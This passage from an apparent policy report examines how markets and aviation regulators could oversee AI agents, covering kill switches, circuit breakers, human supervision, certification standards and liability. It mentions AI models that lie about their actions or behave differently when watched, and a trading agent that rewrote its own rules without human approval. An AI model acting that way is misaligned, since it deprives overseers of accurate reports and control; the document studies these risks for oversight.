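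In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and ended trading for the day at 7%. The market reached both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within a quarter of an hour, paused, and reached 7% within about two minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. After the first pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day, which gave them good reason to sell quickly. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

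Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that share prices in Taiwan sped up as they approached the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this at the lower limit, where hurried selling would show up. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit leads to a short auction. The March 2020 halts do little to settle the question, because three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, when investors were still reacting to overnight news.

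Researchers also struggle to separate the effect of a threshold from the effect of the bad news that brought the price near it. The evidence suggests that a halt can hasten selling when it could keep investors from trading for a long time and the next threshold is close. A short pause with widely spaced thresholds seems less likely to do so.

### A kill switch for AI agents

A kill switch can stop one algorithm, one firm's orders or a whole market. Since 2018, European rules have required algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. British officials are now considering whether the whole market needs something similar for AI agents.

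At a European Central Bank forum on 30 June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that herding by AI agents could amplify price swings, especially if the agents' goals drift from what their owners intended (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on simulations to find which features of agents cause herding. Breeden suggested that this work could also explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" in case faulty AI models cause a collapse.

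CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* listed kill switches among the measures under consideration. Breeden herself only suggested studying them and proposed no design. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, went further in September and called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

Some members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium had already asked whether a kill switch could disrupt vital functions by accident, for example by shutting off a system but also impeding payments across the financial system. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record the question from a February meeting that Breeden co-chaired. Members also observed that AI agents may act so fast that kill switches and circuit breakers come too late. The minutes state that the members' views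 do not indicate the Bank's future policy.

A switch that stops new trades but lets existing debts settle is better than one that stops trading and payments together. If a trader has borrowed to buy shares and the price falls, the lender can demand more cash the same day. If the switch had also stopped payments, the trader could not send money they already had, and the lender might then be unable to pay someone else.

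Stopping only the AI agents could also backfire. Suppose traders are offering to buy 10,000 shares, and AI agents placed 9,000 of those offers. If the switch removes the agents, a sale of 2,000 shares exhausts the remaining offers and the price collapses. Halting all trading avoids this, but it also prevents investors from selling while prices elsewhere may be falling. In October 1987 Hong Kong's stock exchange closed for four days, and its main index fell by a third on the day it reopened. The closure did not cause the whole loss, because prices abroad had fallen in the meantime.

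Authorities might instead cut a particular agent off from the services it needs. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, proposes doing this through card networks and payment systems, much as banks already block money laundering. If an agent relies on those systems, withdrawing its access acts as a kill switch and requires no change to its code. The post argues that enforcement need not be perfect, as long as the networks are centralised enough to make unwanted behaviour difficult. This approach suits an agent that makes purchases, but it would do less about a trading agent that can lose millions in a minute, because someone would first have to identify the agent and decide to exclude it.

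### What a supervisor can do in the time available

Many firms rely on a human supervisor when other safeguards fail. How much that person can do depends largely on the time available:

| Time available | Example | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Thousandths of a second | A program sends an order | Nothing, except set limits beforehand |
| Seconds | TCAS tells a pilot to climb | Carry out one practised response |
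| Minutes | An unexpected holding grows on a trading screen | Recognise a familiar fault and stop the program |
| 15 minutes | The whole market halts | Compare records, raise cash and agree on a plan |
| Hours | SMART recommends a new route | Check the forecast and consult colleagues |

A "human in the loop" must approve each of an agent's actions before it happens. If an agent proposes 2,000 orders an hour and each takes 10 seconds to check, the firm needs at least six people who do nothing else. Breeden thought it was probably unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes. CNA reported that earlier that month the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had also called AI agents a distinct challenge to human oversight.

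The alternative is to let the agent act while a person watches, but people are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran experiments prompted by the work of radar operators and showed that people miss more signals after about half an hour. Alarms help, but people learn to wait when some of them are false. If an algorithm has a dangerous fault on one day in 1,000, and its alarm always detects the fault but also sounds on 2% of normal days, only about one alarm in 21 is real. Stopping the algorithm at every alarm will lose the firm a good deal of trade, but a supervisor who waits to be sure may act too late.

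Even an alert supervisor may choose the wrong remedy, as Knight's staff did when they removed the working code. Firms can reduce this risk for failures they foresee by planning the response in advance, so that the supervisor has less to work out under pressure. The Bank of England's June minutes describe a proposal for firms to identify the type of failure, find signals that reveal it, decide the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and prepare controls to contain it. Members also suggested simulated crises as an alternative where a human in the loop is impractical. Simulations may reveal weak controls before a real fault occurs, but they cannot stop a fault in progress.

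An agent is harder to supervise when people don't understand it. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. A supervisor might then see every order and still not know whether the agent was following a sound strategy. Brunnermeier recommends dividing markets into segments to preserve a human fallback. This would help only if people traded in their segment often enough to stay skilled, much as air traffic controllers need regular practice.

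The supervisor also cannot rely on the agent's account of what it has done. Answering a question after the speech, Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching, according to the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網. A firm should therefore monitor the orders that reach the exchange and the holdings its broker reports, and check the agent's account against them.

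Breeden also said that a human must take responsibility for the models. A named person who will answer for an agent's losses has a strong reason to set tight limits before it starts. But being responsible doesn't help that person notice a fault any faster once the agent is running.

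## What evidence do regulators require before an agent is used?

Both an agent and its safeguards, such as order limits or run-time monitors, need to be checked before use. In aviation this usually means certification, which *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines as an independent body's finding that a system complies with regulations. The body relies on standards, in which panels of experts explain how to demonstrate compliance. Trading firms mostly check their own algorithms and keep records that regulators can request.

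### How the worst outcome decides the amount of evidence

Aviation engineers first assess how much harm a failure could do. This assessment sets the software level, which determines how much evidence the regulator expects. DO-178C is the standard for software on aircraft. DO-278A, published in Europe as ED-109A, covers ground systems such as those controllers use.

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate for an aircraft system, per flight hour | DO-178C level | DO-178C objectives | DO-278A level |
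|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (loss of the aircraft) | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | AL1 |
| Hazardous (a few deaths or serious injuries) | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | AL2 |
| Major (much heavier workload for the crew) | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | AL3 |
| Minor | 10⁻³, as a guide | D | 26 | AL5 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 | AL6 |

AL4 lies between AL3 and AL5 and has no equivalent among the levels for aircraft software. An objective is something the developer must show it has achieved, such as testing the code against each requirement. Someone other than the person who did the work must verify 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, but only two at level D.

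The rates in the table are for a whole aircraft system, including its sensors and wiring. DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to the software itself, because nobody could test it for long enough to confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹. The standard is based on the assumption that more careful development leaves fewer dangerous faults. Decades of service support this, but engineers have little direct evidence of how much safer level A software is than level B.

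In ground systems, a fault that controllers can't see is often more dangerous than one they can. A controller knows immediately that something is wrong when a radar screen goes blank, but if the screen shows an aircraft 5 miles from its true position, the controller may steer another aircraft into it. Software that could show a false position therefore needs a higher assurance level than software that could only blank the screen.

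Engineers can also misjudge how much harm a failure would do. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as only "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. This assumption about people, like the one at Überlingen, was wrong. In two crashes in 2018 and 2019, the pilots could not regain control and 346 people died.

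The level also sets how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. At level C they must run every statement. At level B every decision in the program must also come out both ways. At level A the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Take a program that alerts the controller if two aircraft are closing and are either within 5 miles or less than two minutes apart. Four tests are enough:

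| Closing? | Within 5 miles? | Less than two minutes apart? | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in whether the aircraft are closing, which shows that this condition affects the decision. The first and third rows show the same for distance, and the last two rows show it for time. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 such tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

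### What a proof can replace

A supplement called DO-333 lets developers use formal verification in place of some reviews and tests. It applies to both standards. For the flight-planning software that failed in Britain in 2023, a developer could have offered a proof that the program handles every valid flight plan, instead of results from a sample of plans. The developer would then need to provide:

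- evidence that the method never reports a false property as true
- a justification for every assumption, such as that no two waypoints on a route share a name
- evidence that the proof applies to the program that will run, as well as to a model of it
- evidence that the proof tool is reliable, unless something else checks its output.

The second item might have exposed the fault, because an engineer trying to justify the assumption about names could have found it was false.

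Tests also reveal code that never runs, so a developer who replaces the tests has to look for it in another way. Knight Capital did not have to follow this rule, but a search for code that no current requirement needed should have found Power Peg.

The DO-333 supplement still requires developers to run some tests on the actual computer, because a proof about the code won't reveal that the processor is too slow. Before the supplement appeared in 2011, Airbus had already used proofs instead of some tests of individual functions in the A380's software.

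The ACAS X theorems would have earned little credit under DO-333, which mainly covers whether the code gives the advice that its requirements specify. The theorems concern whether that advice keeps aircraft apart.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It covers the people and procedures around the software as well as the software. For the storm-avoidance tool, which returns aircraft safely from up to 15 miles off their route, part of it might look like this:

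| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is safe within 15 miles of the route | A proof about the model and tests of the code | Stronger winds than the model allows |
| Controllers do not rely on it further out | An on-screen warning and simulator sessions | Busy controllers who ignore the warning |
| Controllers can cope if it fails | Trials with the tool switched off | Fewer staff on duty than in the trials |

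The safety case would also specify the airspace and traffic it covers and who will check that the assumptions stay true. A proof would support only the first row.

In the European Union, an air traffic control provider must assess the safety of a change to its equipment, procedures or staffing before making it. The regulator decides which assessments to review, and a change under review can't go ahead without its approval. The maintenance in Zurich on the night of the Überlingen collision shows why the assessment should cover temporary changes too.

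A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A reviewer who looks for reasons the safety case might be wrong gives some protection.

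### Why learned components fit badly

Developers following DO-178C trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. A neural network can't be traced this way because no single weight implements a requirement such as "turn away from an intruder ahead".

The coverage tests also lose most of their value. In the ACAS Xu drone networks, one decision inside a loop can determine whether each neuron passes on its total or zero. A single encounter in which some neurons pass on zero and others pass on their totals would test both outcomes of that decision. The developer would then have full coverage from one test but almost no evidence about how the drone behaves in other encounters.

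The training data partly takes the place of written requirements, so regulators need evidence about the data. If a network is meant to work at speeds from 100 to 300 knots, but nearly all its training encounters were below 200, it could perform well on average and still give poor advice at high speed. European guidance therefore asks developers to state the conditions in which the network will operate and show that the data represents them. They must also test the network on data not used in training.

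ACAS Xu is an easy case because its designers already had a table of correct scores for the network to imitate. Developers would find it much harder to show that an agent gives the right instructions if it learns to control traffic through trial and error, because they would have no such table.

Fisher and colleagues also found that most existing standards contain little or nothing about autonomy and uncertainty. These standards usually leave difficult decisions to a qualified person, but an autonomous agent may operate without one.

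### What aviation regulators have written about AI so far

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects them to make AI easier to introduce while maintaining the current level of safety. The proposal also supports controlled experiments in lower-risk areas, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes an expert who lists air traffic management among the fields that EASA's guidance covers.

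The proposal is not yet binding. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the industry was still waiting for EASA's responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, meant to fit the general specifications into the rules for each field of aviation, had not yet appeared.

EASA is also extending its concept paper, the guidance it uses to develop its rules. It published a draft of the third issue in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. Ryan reports that the draft adds reinforcement learning and "Level 3" AI. Both matter for air traffic control, because researchers often use reinforcement learning to train agents that control traffic, and an agent in charge of a sector would probably be Level 3.

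mefby's *EASA AI concept paper*, a personal essay, explains the levels. At Level 2 the AI works with a person who still has most of the responsibility. At Level 3A the AI makes and carries out decisions while a person watches from a distance and can step in when alerted. At Level 3B nobody supervises it. The essay adds that EASA still wants the strength of the evidence to depend on how much damage a failure could cause. An agent that suggests maintenance jobs would therefore need much less than one that gives pilots headings.

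EUROCAE and SAE International, which write aviation standards, began work in 2019 on a joint standard for developing machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. They limited the first edition to models that engineers train before release and do not change in service. A regulator could accept the standard as a way to comply with its rules, as regulators do with DO-178C for airborne software.

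The American regulator, the FAA, published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA wants to start with low-risk uses and build on experience. The roadmap sets out principles and plans but no requirements that an applicant could meet. Neither Europe nor the United States has a settled route to approval for an agent that keeps learning while it controls traffic.

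### What European rules ask of a trading firm

Financial market regulators share concerns about AI, such as whether firms can explain their systems and who is accountable for them. Malik (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Governance* that they differ on how much to write into fixed rules and how much to leave to supervisors' judgement.

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules on trading algorithms. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires a firm to test an algorithm away from the live market before using it or substantially changing it. The tests must give grounds for believing that the algorithm will not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it will keep working in stressed markets. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise its release, and the firm must limit how much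 a newly released algorithm can trade.

The firm assesses all its trading systems and controls once a year. Its risk managers write a report, internal auditors examine it, and senior managers approve it. Stress tests must use twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume the firm handled in the previous six months. The firm's monitoring must produce an alert within five seconds of a problem.

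If Knight Capital had been subject to these rules, the limits on new algorithms might have helped more than the tests. The new code worked, and a test environment would not have contained the eighth server, which still had the old software. At that day's average rate, Knight's unwanted holdings would have grown by about $12.5 million before even an alert within five seconds arrived.

Trading firms must tell their national regulator that they use algorithms. The regulator can ask how the algorithms work but doesn't have to approve each one. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, issued a supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading. Such briefings help national regulators apply existing rules consistently and do not create new duties for firms.

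### American and British practice

American rules put more weight on controls and people. Brokers must apply limits to orders, and since 2017 FINRA, the industry's own regulator, has required the people mainly responsible for designing a broker's trading algorithms to register and pass an examination. The examination tests their knowledge of trading and its rules, so it provides no evidence about any particular algorithm.

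In 2015 the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, proposed rules that would have let its staff inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena. Firms objected strongly because their code contains their trading strategies. The agency withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead. Aviation regulators meet less resistance when they examine a manufacturer's design, partly because competitors' equipment has to meet the same published standard.

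Britain kept the EU regulation in its own law after leaving the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also expects banks to keep a list of their algorithms that names the person responsible for each. Firms must certify every year that the people who approve their trading algorithms are fit for the job.

### One firm's algorithm and everyone else's

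The European rule against contributing to disorderly trading concerns the whole market, but each firm tests for it alone. The five funds whose sales turned a 3% fall into one of 15.5% could therefore all pass every test in the regulation. Fund C's testers, for example, would find that selling its block lowers the price by £2.50, which they might reasonably accept. They would not know that funds A and B would sell just before fund C, or that fund C's sale would cause fund D to sell.

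European exchanges must ask their members to certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid disorderly trading. Each member tests its algorithms separately, so the certificates don't show how different members' algorithms would behave together. The exchange can't predict this either, because it sees every order that reaches it but not the limits at which each program would sell.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment, and open environments with no central authority. Failures between organisations can fall outside any one organisation's controls. The report covers agents that run on language models and does not study trading, but an exchange resembles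 its second type of system.

Aviation regulators examine interactions between agents more often than financial regulators do. Because units of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) share a common standard, their designers can test them in pairs. But the FAA could not show that it had recently reviewed the helicopter route involved in the 2025 midair collision near Washington.

The two sectors compare as follows:

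| | Aircraft equipment | Air traffic control on the ground in the EU | Trading algorithm in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence covers | The equipment and its software | A change to equipment, procedures or staffing | One firm's algorithm and controls |
| When | Before approval and after changes | Before the change | Before use, after substantial changes and once a year |
| Who judges it | The manufacturer, then the regulator | The service provider and, for some changes, the regulator | The firm |
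| Against what number | Fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour | Safety targets set for the service | The firm's own limits, twice its recent peak load and alerts within five seconds |

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, once gave a figure for the third column. Air traffic management was to contribute directly to at most 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or about one in 65 million hours. This figure, like the one for aircraft equipment, measures harm to the people on board. The trading figures measure how much load a firm's systems can take and how fast they respond. A firm could meet all of them and still help cause a market crash, and regulators have no agreed limit on acceptable disruption.

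### Who is liable for an agent?

American officials have not decided what further evidence to demand for AI agents. Corso (2026), in *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*, reported in May that the CFTC's chair, Michael Selig, might introduce rules on the use of AI by exchanges and other firms. In a speech covered by Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*, he promised to take account of the risks and asked the industry for its views. His open questions include who is liable when an agent does harm and whether firms should run "know your agent" checks.

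The second phrase is modelled on "know your customer", the rule that a bank must verify who its customers are. A broker might need to find out who owns an agent, what it has permission to do, and which model it runs on. This information would help investigators trace an unlawful order, but it would be weak evidence of how the agent will behave, since even identical copies of one language model made different choices in the simulated fund.

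India already holds regulated firms responsible for the results of any AI tools they use, under an amendment that took effect on 10 February 2025, according to The Statesman's *Accountability for AI and ML outcomes in regulated entities* (2025). SEBI, the country's securities regulator, argued in a board paper that this would "bring in more seriousness" among users of such tools. It may do so where firms buy AI from outside suppliers, because a firm responsible for a tool's failures has more reason to ask the supplier for evidence.

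The Statesman's article calls the rule insufficient and points to the damage a flash crash could do in India's enormous derivatives market. Liability is also hard to apply to herding. If the five funds all sell within their limits, a court may find that none of them did anything wrong.

### How can a regulator approve a strategy that rewrites itself?

Whalesbook's *Sebi's Tech Gambit* reports that exchanges in India must approve every algorithmic trading strategy and that each algorithm must have its own identification tag. Under SEBI's rules for small investors' algorithms, a product whose logic is hidden from its users also needs a new registration whenever that logic changes. In late 2026 a SEBI official asked how this could work for a strategy that rewrites itself.

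AllPath, the trading agent that revised its own rules every night, made 56 changes without human approval in about five weeks. If an exchange took a week to approve each version, the agent would have made about 11 more changes before the approval arrived. The firm could freeze the agent during each review, but would then lose much of the benefit of its adapting.

An exchange could instead approve the limits within which the strategy may change. American medical regulators already do this in a similar way, letting manufacturers of AI devices describe certain future changes in advance and get them approved together. For a trading agent, the limits might cover the size of its holdings, the shares it may trade and the losses at which it must stop. The evidence would have to show that separate code enforces those limits whatever the agent rewrites. AllPath's 12% limit was misread, yet an official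 who looked only at the written rule would have approved it.

Since 2019, SEBI has required brokers to report twice a year on any AI they use for trading and other work. *SEBI's Artificial Intelligence (AI) And Machine Learning (ML) Reporting Framework* (Rana, 2025) notes that even brokers that use no AI must file a return. In a June 2025 consultation, SEBI proposed testing, independent audits and logs detailed enough to reconstruct events in order, according to Express Computer's *SEBI Prepares for Next Lap of Regulatory Measures for AI*. SEBI also suggested lighter rules for AI that does not directly affect customers.

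In November 2026 SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said SEBI would soon issue detailed AI guidelines. According to Mint's *Sebi to issue AI guidelines for capital markets soon* (2026), they are expected to keep critical decisions under human oversight. SEBI would still have to decide whether each nightly change a trading strategy makes to its own rules counts as a critical decision. If it does, someone must review every change, and if it doesn't, small changes could add up to a strategy that nobody would have approved as a whole.

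### The 2020 framework, applied to one agent from each sector

Fisher, Mascardi and their co-authors propose a framework that helps regulators divide up such problems by separating an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer handles fast, low-level control, such as correcting for a gust of wind. The rules layer follows explicit rules, such as the Rules of the Air. The principles layer handles situations where the rules conflict or do not apply, using general priorities such as protecting people before property.

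Each layer needs different evidence. Engineers can test reactions or analyse them with control theory. They can formally verify that an agent follows its rules, once someone has written the rules precisely enough. For principles, someone must first decide the priorities. The framework's suggested starting point is what regulators already require of the person the agent would replace.

Here is how the layers might apply to an AI agent that controls a sector of airspace, the long-term aim of Project Bluebird, and to AllPath:

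| Layer | Agent controlling a sector | AllPath |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Choose a turn that keeps two aircraft 5 miles apart | Send an order of the intended size and price |
| Rules | Give no conflicting instruction to a crew that is following TCAS | Stay within order limits and do not manipulate prices |
| Principles | Decide which of two aircraft in trouble to help first | Decide whether to sell in a crash when selling will deepen it |

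The framework fits the air traffic agent fairly well. Human controllers need a licence, so regulators already have a list of the skills and knowledge the job requires. Many of the rules are explicit, and controllers broadly agree that safety matters more than avoiding delay. The evidence would be weakest for the principles, because emergencies vary so much that no test or proof could cover them all.

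AllPath is harder to assess even at the rules layer. Code can enforce a limit on orders, but whether an order is manipulative can depend on why the trader placed it. Sarao's offence was placing orders he meant to cancel, but honest traders often cancel orders too. The 2020 paper describes a similar problem, comparing a car that speeds because it has the wrong limit stored with one that speeds because that seems the best way to avoid an accident. A certifier would need a reliable record of the agent's reasons, and a language model's written explanation may not be reliable.

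The framework also grades autonomy by how much attention a person must give the agent. An air traffic agent has partial autonomy if a controller must watch it constantly and be ready to step in immediately. At the "high" grade, the operator can safely leave the system alone within stated circumstances. AllPath ran its nightly reviews unattended after August, even though four of its strategies had at one point gone unmonitored for days. How people use an agent is therefore poor evidence of how much autonomy it is fit for.

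A certifier would have little to test AllPath against at the principles layer, because regulators have not decided when an agent should accept a loss to keep the market steady. They generally let traders protect their own money in a crash.
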